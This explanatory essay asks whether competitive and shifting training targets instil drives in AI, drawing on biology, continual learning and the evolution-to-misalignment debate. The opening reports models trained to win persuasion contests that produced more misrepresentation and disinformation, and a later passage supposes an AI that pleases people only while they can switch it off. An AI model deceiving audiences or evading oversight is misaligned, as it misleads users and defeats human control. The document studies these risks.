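Language models could represent status in a much richer way, and researchers have trained some of them to win contests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and post about news on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the message most of them preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

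Another language model checked the messages for harmful content, such as false claims about a product. The table shows results for the version that learned from comments. A win rate above 50% means the audience preferred the trained model's messages to the original's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
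| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that, after training, both models used more populist language in the elections task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more on social media. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was that Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training. Human participants, like the simulated people, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

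The largest relative increases are less dramatic in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The link between winning and harm is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract pairs some figures from different training runs. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but were hardly any more successful.

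The contest selected for persuasion, and dishonesty increased too. As in social selection, a message succeeded only by beating another one. But the models had no contact with their rivals and no information about who they were, and no rank carried over from one contest to the next. The simulated audience also stayed the same. These results show that competition can reward behaviour that developers tried to forbid, which is closer to Hendrycks's worry about markets than to a dominance hierarchy.

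### What zero-sum games leave out

Much competitive training uses two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, which are poor settings for hierarchies. A subordinate yields because a fight would be worse for both sides than giving way. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is worse for both sides than another, so a chess program that gives way loses and gains nothing in return.

These games also lack other conditions that hierarchies depend on. A program like AlphaZero starts each game with no record of earlier results. It does not need to recognise its opponent, and there is no shared food or territory for the winner to control between games. Team games change this only partly. The hide-and-seek agents shared a reward with their teammates, so they had nothing to gain from outranking them.

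Settings that meet these conditions would have many agents that keep their identities, meet repeatedly and compete for limited resources, such as computing time, money or users' attention. Groups of AI agents that work together for long periods could come to resemble such a setting if developers rewarded each agent for its own results. They would resemble it less if the agents shared a reward or developers regularly replaced them with fresh copies.

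Zero-sum training could still produce a different motive, a general desire to win. If every game ends in +1 for one player and −1 for the other, a player's lead over its opponent is always twice its own score. An agent that wants a high score and one that wants to be ahead will behave identically in these games, so a developer can't tell from the training results which one the process has produced.

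### How to tell a drive from a learned means

A simple test for such a drive is to remove the reward for rank and see whether the behaviour continues. If an agent attacked rivals only to get apples, it should stop once it learns that attacks no longer bring any. None of the four experiments described above included this test. GameSmith and *Peer Pressure*, the 2026 studies that trained language models in contests, measured skills such as reasoning and resistance to attack, which would not show whether the models had such a drive.

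Persistence alone would not prove that an agent has a drive. Psychologists face the same problem with rats trained to press a lever for food. When researchers make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, some rats press less, which suggests they were pressing to get the food. Others, especially after long training, keep pressing from habit. An AI model whose parameters no longer change may likewise keep attacking rivals because it cannot unlearn the response.

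A drive should also lead an agent to find new ways of getting what it wants, and to give up other things for it. Suppose a model can choose either 8 points each for itself and a rival, or 6 for itself and 2 for the rival. A model that only wants points will choose the first option. A model that gives up 2 points to finish ahead, in an unfamiliar game where being ahead brings no later benefit, is behaving as if it values rank for its own sake. The capture-the-flag agents come closest to having such a motive built in, because an evolved internal reward for tagging opponents would still apply in a game where tagging didn't help them win.

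Rachum and colleagues propose a related experiment for future work, in which high rank has disadvantages, as it often does for animals. If agents kept seeking the top position when its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, even while they could still learn, it would be more plausible that they had a drive for status than that they sought it as a means to something else.

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who compete for status, so a model might choose the 6–2 split because it is imitating a competitive person. Researchers would also need to give the same choices to the model before its competitive training, and to a copy trained on similar tasks without a rival. If only the model trained against rivals preferred to finish ahead, that would be evidence that the contests had produced the preference.

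## How does a changing target affect what is learned?

A change in rivals, climate or graders can change which behaviour does best. The effect on an organism or a neural network depends mainly on how fast the target changes compared with adaptation, and on whether old conditions return. If the change is slow, selection can replace one trait with another. If conditions switch back and forth quickly, selection may favour a trait that does tolerably well in all of them, or an ability to detect the current conditions and respond to them.

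### Tracking, compromise, plasticity and learning

Peppered moths are an example of tracking, in which selection keeps changing a population's traits to fit new conditions. Around Manchester, dark moths made up more than 90% of the population by the end of the 19th century. Britain passed clean-air laws in the 1950s, the trees became paler, and dark moths were rare again by the early 2000s.

A compromise does moderately well in every condition. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins reported that great tits near Oxford laid eight or nine eggs on average, although clutches of about twelve produced the most surviving young. They attributed this to how badly large clutches do in bad years. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a lineage that triples in good years and shrinks to a fifth in bad ones is at 0.6 times its starting size after one of each. A lineage that grows by a factor of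 1.2 every year reaches 1.44 times its starting size over the same two years. Biologists call this kind of compromise bet-hedging. Some desert plants hedge differently, by producing seeds that germinate in different years.

A conditional strategy depends on a cue. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* gives the example of zooplankton, tiny drifting animals that grow armour when predators threaten them. This is phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. It can be irreversible, like the armour, or reversible throughout life.

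In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) used simulations to test which of these responses evolves. Their organisms lived for five time steps and needed a level of insulation that matched the temperature, which rose and fell in a regular cycle. The team varied the number of generations per cycle and how well a cue predicted the coming temperature. Organisms could inherit a fixed level of insulation, produce one of two levels at random, or adjust to the cue with some loss of fitness.

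When the cue was reliable and the cycle fast, reversible plasticity evolved. Somewhat slower cycles favoured a single adjustment during development, because the benefit of later adjustments no longer outweighed their fitness penalty. When the cue was unreliable, very slow cycles led to tracking and faster ones to bet-hedging. In a later simulation, *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, plasticity consistently evolved when a cycle took fewer than 100 generations and predictability was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was reversible when a cycle took 10 generations or fewer. These rough thresholds depend on the fitness penalty for plasticity.

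Botero and colleagues also changed the speed or predictability of the cycle after populations had adapted to it. Populations usually survived if the same kind of response still worked, but were more likely to collapse if they needed a different one.

Populations do not always track slow, predictable changes in their environment, although theory predicts that they will. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* describes an experiment in which marine phytoplankton evolved under temperature swings of this kind. Half of the replicate populations adapted to extreme warmth and the rest to a less extreme temperature, which looks more like bet-hedging than tracking. The swings may have been too large to track.

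Learning within a lifetime is more flexible still, because an animal can find a good response to conditions that its ancestors never met. In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that they had bred fruit flies for this ability. They offered flies two flavours of jelly to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then removed the quinine and raised only the eggs laid afterwards on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so no inborn preference could work for long. Within 15 generations, the flies learned better, but selection for learning also made their larvae worse at competing when food was scarce.

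In a later experiment, also with fruit flies, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens separately varied how often the better choice changed between generations and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated it. Learning evolved when the better choice changed often and experience was reliable. If the better choice stays the same, an inborn preference leads flies to it without the mistakes that learning involves.

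Because of these mistakes, selection should favour fast learners. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models a childhood in which every failure at a task carries some risk of death. Success therefore depends on the chance of surviving the whole of childhood, not just on ability at the end of it. A fast learner with survival chances of 80%, 95% and 95% over three periods has a 72% chance of surviving all three. A slow learner with chances of 80%, 80% and 99% ends up more skilled but has only a 63% chance of surviving all three.

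### Goals that share subproblems

So far the target has selected for one trait or another. It can also affect how an organism is put together. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, by evolving simulated electronic circuits. They started from random circuits, made random changes, and kept those that came closest to computing a required function. One goal was

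$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Both therefore require the same two XOR calculations and differ only in how they combine the results.

Under a constant goal, evolution typically produced compact, tangled circuits. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it produced modular circuits, with a separate part for each XOR and a third part that combined them. One modular circuit used 11 logic gates, compared with 10 for one that evolved under a constant goal. After a switch, a few changes to the connections between modules were enough to meet the new goal.

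Changing the goal could also make evolution faster. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) compared how many generations circuits took to reach a perfect solution. On the hardest goals, switching between goals with shared subproblems was about 95 (± 45) times as fast as keeping the goal constant. Of three other ways of switching, one was about 45 times as fast, another was about 2.5 times as fast, and the third was slower.

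The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a constant goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another when held constant therefore has a speed-up about five times as large, and takes only about twice as long when goals switch.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain the effect with a much simpler system. In the simplest case, one output depends on two inputs with strengths $a$ and $b$, and strong connections carry a small cost, $\varepsilon(a^2 + b^2)$. The two goals require

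$$a + b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a - b = 1$$

Many pairs of numbers satisfy each goal on its own. For the first goal, the pair with the smallest penalty is $a = b = 0.5$, which uses both inputs. Only $a = 1$, $b = 0$ satisfies both goals, and it is modular because the output depends on a single input. Alternating between the goals leads selection to this pair.

Under the first goal alone, a population quickly reaches some pair that adds up to 1, then moves slowly towards the pair with the lowest penalty at a rate proportional to $2\varepsilon$. If the goals alternate very quickly, the rate becomes $2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is about 100 times as fast when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. However, the slow stage under the constant goal begins after the population has met that goal. In this simple case, alternating the goals therefore speeds up the search for the best design, but a population with a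 constant goal finds an adequate design just as quickly.

### Do natural environments change this way?

The main criticism is that modular circuits can evolve without a moving target. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. Half of the experiments selected only for correct answers. The others also selected for fewer and shorter connections, since real connections take energy to build and maintain. The goal stayed constant for 25,000 generations. The researchers then moved networks that solved the task perfectly to a related one, in which the pattern could be on either side, and did the same in reverse.

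| Typical result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left from right | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Penalizing connections made networks more modular and quicker to adapt, even when their goal had never changed. Combining the penalty with switching goals produced even more modularity. Switching goals alone had little effect when the switches were too infrequent, and Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or do so often enough to produce modularity.

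*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* provides some evidence from nature. Clune and colleagues cite it as finding that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolisms, but a correlation between species could have other causes.

Switching between related goals can also help a population adapt to later ones. *Facilitated Variation* found that genomes which evolved under switching goals carried information about past goals, which helped them adapt to new goals of a similar kind. ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* describes a 2025 study in which digital populations repeatedly returned to familiar environments. They evolved genomes that a single mutation could switch from suiting one environment to suiting the other.

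*The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated populations in many variable environments. Change helped some populations reach higher fitness and hindered others, according to the University of Vermont's *One and done not enough PNAS study challenges traditional biological research*.

### Forgetting in neural networks

A neural network that learns tasks one after another often behaves like a population that tracks its environment. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two. It rapidly lost the ability to add one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the loss on the current task does not protect the parameters used for an earlier task.

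Besides training on old examples, as self-play does when it brings back past opponents, developers can protect important parameters. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on parameter $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, so parameters that mattered little can change freely. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill, but it did worse than ten separate networks.

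If tasks alternate quickly, a network has less time to forget each one, and training on a mixture of them can produce other outcomes seen in biology. If the input reveals which task the network faces, it can learn a conditional strategy. Otherwise, it has to compromise when the tasks conflict.

### Loss of plasticity

Training on a long series of tasks can also make a network worse at learning new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of plasticity, where "plasticity" means the ability to keep learning rather than the biological response to a cue. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in *Nature* in 2024.

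In one experiment, networks learned a series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish photographs of two kinds of object. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average. The team tested each network on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

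In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object and then 5 more at a time, up to 100. At first its earlier training helped. By the end, it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

As training went on, more of the networks' units stopped responding to any input, the parameters grew larger, and the remaining units became less varied. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a very small share of the least useful units to random values. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn over thousands of tasks. Penalising large parameters also helped.

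In 2025 J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues compared two remedies for loss of plasticity, resetting whole units and resetting individual connections. Resetting connections worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady scale. Otherwise the two methods worked equally well. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that, before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface becomes nearly flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

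Loss of plasticity could also affect self-play, where the learner's own progress keeps changing its training data. Dohare and colleagues found that a simulated walking robot eventually got worse when the ground's friction kept changing. They also found that reinforcement learning sometimes deteriorated in a constant environment, where only the robot's own behaviour changed its data. AlphaZero kept improving for a long time, so self-play does not always run into this problem early. Animals partly avoid it because each generation grows new brains, whereas a network usually carries the effects of all its earlier training.

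### Does a changing opponent teach a network to want to win?

When opponents keep changing but a win always earns the same reward, a trick that beats one opponent may soon stop working. A network that represents what counts as winning, and works out how to win from the current position, should cope with more opponents than one that memorises tricks. This is a reason to expect changing opponents to favour a general aim of winning. The circuits that evolved under switching goals also support this expectation, because they kept the parts that all their goals had in common.

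Like the goal of winning, some habits stay useful when opponents change. In chess, keeping the king safe and capturing undefended pieces help against almost everyone. A network could learn thousands of such habits, each tied to a kind of position, and score as well in training as one that had learned the goal of winning. The programs in Digital Red Queen became more general over time, which fits either explanation.

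In a 2022 interpretability study, Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined saved versions of AlphaZero with probes, which are simple models that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity. The probes could read many human chess concepts, such as which side had more material and whether a player threatened checkmate. AlphaZero also represents its chance of winning, but its developers trained it to predict the game's result, so this does not show that it developed an aim of winning by itself.

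In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. In puzzles where the network found the right line of play, a probe of its internal activity could predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on the square of that future move damaged the network's choice of current move far more than altering it on most other squares. The network was therefore using information about later moves, which simple reactions to the current position would not explain. However, the puzzles required looking ahead, so the network may rely on simpler reactions in other positions.

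In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network they had trained to predict legal moves in Othello kept track of the whole board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that it did so largely through many local rules, each covering particular squares and moves. The network was not trained to win, so these findings show only that an apparently unified ability can be made of many narrow ones.

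The closest evidence about goals comes from a one-player game. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location, and could steer the network towards other places by altering them. The network seemed to have several goals that applied in different situations, even though its reward had never changed.

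None of these studies compared networks trained against changing opponents with similar networks trained against fixed ones, so they can't show what effect the changing opponents had. They also can't show whether a chess network would try to win at anything else, because it can only output chess moves. The studies give some support to each side of the disagreement about what AlphaGo's training instils.

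A better test would use a network that reads the rules as part of its input. Researchers could train one copy against a fixed set of opponents and another against opponents that keep learning, then give both an unfamiliar rule, such as one that makes the player who loses all their pieces the winner. If the second copy more readily planned to win under the new rule, that would be evidence that changing opponents favour a general aim of winning. If both kept protecting their pieces, habits would be the better explanation of their play.

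## Does a moving target weaken the argument from evolution to AI misalignment?

People have children because of desire, affection and other drives, rather than from a wish to spread their genes. A chess program that won by following thousands of separate habits, rather than by aiming to win, would be similar. Researchers who fear misalignment often cite this feature of human evolution. One objection to their argument, the fixed-loss disanalogy, is that AI training has a fixed loss while evolution's target moves. The debate over this objection helps show which forms of the argument require evolution to have had a constant target.

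### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala made the objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He was answering the claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies that individuals pass on themselves and those they help others with the same genes pass on. He argued that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

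He illustrates this with a moth breeder who prefers light moths. Of the breeder's 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for light colour, 16 have two copies of a variant for dark colour, and 48 have one of each. All the light moths breed, along with 75% of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene. The second row of the table shows what would happen if the breeder preferred dark moths instead.

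| Breeder prefers | Copies left by each light variant | Copies left by each dark variant | Share of light variants (60% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light moths | 45 | 32.5 | 67.5% |
| Dark moths | 30 | 42.5 | 51.4% |

The fitter variant spreads under both breeders even though they want opposite things, so "selecting for fitness" doesn't distinguish one breeder from the other. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, likewise argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, so biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

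Natural selection can also reverse what it favours. Sotala's example is a cycle like that of the *E. coli* strains described earlier. Selection first favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, then those that stop making the toxin, then those that also stop making the antidote, and finally toxin-makers again. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures doesn't change the criterion like this.

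Sotala also denied that modern people have abandoned the goals that selection gave them. He argued that people have always limited their families, if necessary by infanticide, whereas the usual story is that evolution relied on sexual desire to produce children until contraception broke the link. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. In his view, selection gave people several desires and a flexible way of weighing them, and we still use both. In a 2022 poll, 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

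His alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, states the optimistic conclusion. If people kept caring about children while their abilities grew enormously, an AI system trained only to care about human values might keep doing so even more reliably. He offered this argument cautiously because he distrusts arguments by analogy and thinks there are more direct reasons to worry about AI.

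### Is Go different from evolution?

Leo Gao, who also led the work on reward-model overoptimisation, accepted most of Sotala's facts about evolution but not his conclusion. In a comment on the post, he agreed that supervised learning, such as training on labelled pictures, usually has a stationary objective, but argued that reinforcement learning with several agents often does not. For example, early in training, AlphaGo might win with a tactic that works only against weak networks. The tactic stops working once opponents learn to defend against it.

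Gao also doubted that the traits selection favours are arbitrary. A breeder could pick a colour at random and let only moths of that colour breed, but in nature the colour that hides moths best depends on how pollution has changed the trees. Since moths become darker or lighter according to which colour helps them survive and reproduce, he thought survival and reproduction were closer to the objective than either colour.

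Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, and only the strategies change. He thought the bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again.

This reply compares a strategy in evolution with the scoring rule in self-play. Making a toxin is a way for bacteria to leave more descendants, just as a Go tactic is a way to win. The bacteria that leave fewer descendants never become more common. Self-play can also favor a strategy and later disfavor it under the same scoring rule, as when an agent in rock–paper–scissors learns to play rock and later learns to avoid it.

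Sotala's second reason for treating Go differently was that AlphaGo's rewards consistently train it towards one goal, a winning position on the board. Gao replied that winning positions look very different depending on the opponent's tactics, just as surviving and reproducing look different depending on the dangers an animal faces. If winning always means surrounding more territory, he argued, then reproducing always means having many children. Sotala answered that winning positions are not so different, since the winner has more territory in all of them. This doesn't answer Gao's comparison with having many children. But a Go program receives the board position as input, whereas no animal before humans could have known how many copies of its genes would exist in later generations. This difference in what the learner can detect may make it easier for a program to learn to aim at winning,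 but it doesn't affect whether the target moves.

Gao also suspected that AlphaGo had learned no general drive to win, only many drives that each covered one kind of position. Sotala expected the same, but thought that training would have shaped all these drives towards winning. The probes of chess networks described earlier do not settle how far this is true.

### Selection for conditional traits

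Another commenter challenged the claim that the target changes. When a species moves from a cold place to a warm one, selection stops favouring long fur and starts favouring short fur. But we could also say that selection always favoured growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the warmth. Some animals do have conditional traits like this. In principle, we could describe all of fitness as one enormous strategy that specifies the best response to every condition, and selection would always favour that strategy.

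The same commenter explained why real organisms don't work this way. A species that lives in the cold for long enough loses its adaptations to heat, because selection does not preserve instructions that its members never use. If a harmful mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking an unused instruction in each generation, the chance that a lineage still has it intact after 10,000 generations is

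$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Following a complicated strategy also takes a larger brain, which needs more energy, so a dragonfly that could reason about its own fitness would probably leave fewer descendants than an ordinary one. Similarly, in the simulations by Botero and colleagues, plasticity evolved only when its benefits outweighed its fitness penalty.

The conditional trait is therefore constant only in theory, because at any given time selection acts on the parts of the strategy that current conditions call for. This supports Sotala's description of evolution, but the commenter did not share his optimism. A neural network also has limited capacity, and training it on one task can make it forget another. Even with a constant criterion, training tends to produce the simplest thing that matches human values on the training examples, which may not be human values.

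### Can a process that runs in loops be an optimiser?

Stephen Fowler argued that evolution does not fit an influential definition of an optimiser and that researchers should therefore be more careful about comparing it with AI training. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The paper counts evolution as an optimiser, but Fowler disagreed, mainly because he thought that nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness and that evolution can go in cycles, as with the side-blotched lizards' throat colours, so there is no function that it always increases.

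One reply was that any two things differ, and a difference between evolution and AI training matters only if somebody's argument relies on their being alike in that respect. The commenter thought that neither of Fowler's did. For example, repeatedly replacing $y$ with

$$y\left(1.5 - \frac{x y^2}{2}\right)$$

brings $y$ closer to $1/\sqrt{x}$, provided that it starts near enough. If $x$ is 4, a first guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then about 0.498, and approaches 0.5. The procedure reduces an error that it never calculates. If two computers made identical changes to a network and only one of them calculated the loss, the two networks would be identical too.

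As for loops, the commenter pointed out that the argument from evolution concerns drives such as love and friendship, which seem to have been stable in early humans, and asked whether Fowler would call AlphaZero's self-play an optimiser. AlphaZero's opponent changed at every step, so the best way to play changed too. Its training led to very strong play instead of cycling between strategies, but self-play does not guarantee this.

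Fowler wrote that the example had made him substantially less confident in his argument. He agreed that any reasonable definition should include AlphaZero's training, and that similar training on another game could get stuck in a loop. The one difference he still saw was that a programmer can find and edit the system's rule for checkmate, while nobody can edit a rule for fitness. He also said he had mainly wanted to show a weakness in the 2019 definition. Some AI training has both features he had objected to. In his own example, people prefer light prose after reading dense prose and dense prose after light, so a model trained on their feedback could alternate between the two forever.

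### The version that needs a constant target

Sotala eventually concluded that he and Gao had been discussing different arguments, though Gao was unsure how they differed. Sotala was attacking the argument that evolution selected humans only for genetic fitness, but they came to want very different things, so we should expect an AI system trained towards one goal to depart from it just as drastically. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist begins the argument by saying that humans were "optimized for one thing only". Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* similarly calls inclusive fitness the "outer loss function".

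A moving target weakens this version because it offers another explanation for the mismatch. Suppose selection favoured risk-taking in 55 of the last 100 generations and caution in the other 45. If people today are only slightly attracted to risk, that isn't evidence that selection is bad at producing a love of risk, because the pressures mostly cancelled out. We could also infer little from it about a network that was rewarded for the same behaviour in all 100 rounds of training.

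Defenders of this version can reply that the types that left more descendants became more common in all 100 generations, so evolution has a constant target in the same sense that Go does. However, our ancestors had no concept of a gene until very recently, so selection could rarely favour individuals who deliberately aimed to spread their genes. A modern language model has been trained on text about its developers' goals and may be able to represent those goals from early in post-training. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence about what training produces when it can select a system that aims at the target.

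### The version that does not

The other version is that a learned drive can diverge from the score when conditions change. Sotala accepts it, and Gao considers it the only version that matters. A commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* divides it into two claims. The first is that a learning algorithm with the reward function $X$ will not necessarily create models that want $X$. Every animal is an example, since most cannot understand fitness. The second is that this remains true of a model that fully understands $X$ and knows that training on $X$ created it. Humans are the only example of this.

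Neither claim requires $X$ to have stayed the same. Suppose that one possible network wants $X$ and another wants $Y$, but they behave identically in every situation that comes up in training. If $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$, then

$$L_t(\theta_X) = L_t(\theta_Y)$$

at every step, whether or not $L_t$ changes over time. Training cannot favour the first network for scoring better, because it doesn't. The maze network described earlier had a constant reward for reaching the cheese, yet it sometimes went to the corner where the cheese had always been.

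A moving target might reduce this kind of mismatch. If the cheese had been in many different places during training, a network that headed for the corner would often have missed it and received less reward. But the changes would have to separate the drive to reach the cheese from the drive to reach the corner, which repainting the walls of the maze would not do. Changes can also make the mismatch worse if each set of conditions leaves behind a drive that was useful only under those conditions.

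The changed-conditions version therefore largely avoids the objection that training, unlike evolution, has a fixed loss. But it establishes less than the single-target version was meant to, because it shows that a drive that once raised the score can stop doing so, but not how likely this is or how bad the result would be.

### How far have humans diverged?

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk with Yudkowsky, separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which he hopes everyone can accept, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The second, more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only the way people value fitness.

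The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a comment on Sotala's post that the divergence is huge. A man can have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with less effort than many people put into video games. Almost no men do this, even though those who know about evolution understand what it would do for their fitness. Gwern also rejected the comparison between infanticide and contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Sotala replied that sperm banks didn't exist in the environment where humans evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them.

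That reply explains why men don't donate sperm, but the changed-conditions version gives the same explanation, that selection produced drives that worked in old conditions and conditions then changed. The example also doesn't depend on the target staying constant over thousands of generations. It requires only that men today don't do what would give them the most descendants.

Others regard humans as an evolutionary success because intelligence has let their population grow enormously. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* shows how much such judgements depend on the measure. An ocean bacterium with about $10^{28}$ members may be the most successful known species by number of individuals, while trees do best by weight. But a species can be numerous even if its members do not want to spread their genes, so population growth does not refute either of the two claims about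 $X$.

Gao and Sotala disagreed about how reassuring it is that people still have their old drives. Some drives, such as the one behind blinking, lead to nearly the same behaviour everywhere, while others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. The second kind can suddenly produce very different actions. Gao's example was the eradication of smallpox, which used technology and international organisations that our ancestors didn't have. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might well have celebrated the doctors. If an AI system's drives carried over to new conditions in this way, we would probably be happy with the result.

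His answer assumes that the system's drives were good to begin with. Gao described a system that has always wanted something worthless, such as tiny metal squiggles, and has pleased people only because they could switch it off. Once they no longer can, it stops pleasing them, although its drive hasn't changed. The main open question is whether training would produce a drive like that, and neither the stability of human drives nor the instability of evolution's target settles it.

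### The 2025 book and other criticisms

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe how natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food, which was a good source of energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. They conclude that we can't reliably predict what an AI system will want from what its developers train it to do. This is mainly the changed-conditions version of the argument. It would still hold if selection had favoured a sweet tooth only in some periods, as long as people ended up with one.

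The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book on different grounds, arguing that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would keep maximising their fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can, for example, test a model in unusual situations and retrain it if it behaves badly. This answers the changed-conditions version of the argument better than the fixed-loss disanalogy does, because it concerns whether developers can find situations where a model with the drive they want would behave differently from one with an imitation of it.

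In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope objects to another use of the analogy, as support for a predicted "sharp left turn" in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Proponents compare this to human culture and technology outrunning biological evolution. Pope argues that this happened because evolution built brains that learn far faster than genes change, and then had almost no influence over what they learned. To repeat the process, developers would have to build a learner inside the network with billions of times as much optimising power as the training process, leave human values out of its objective, and let it run without supervision. Models that reason at length before they act may come somewhat closer to this than earlier ones, but developers still choose their training and can change it.

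A related criticism is that evolution is the wrong process to compare with training. Genes build a brain that finds sugar rewarding, but a person learns to like ice cream by eating it. Gradient descent changes the network itself, so a contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* suggests comparing it with learning in a brain. The same contributor thinks that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the comparison with evolution unnecessary. Defenders reply that the comparison with evolution was originally meant only to give an example of a process that selects heavily for something without producing creatures that want it.
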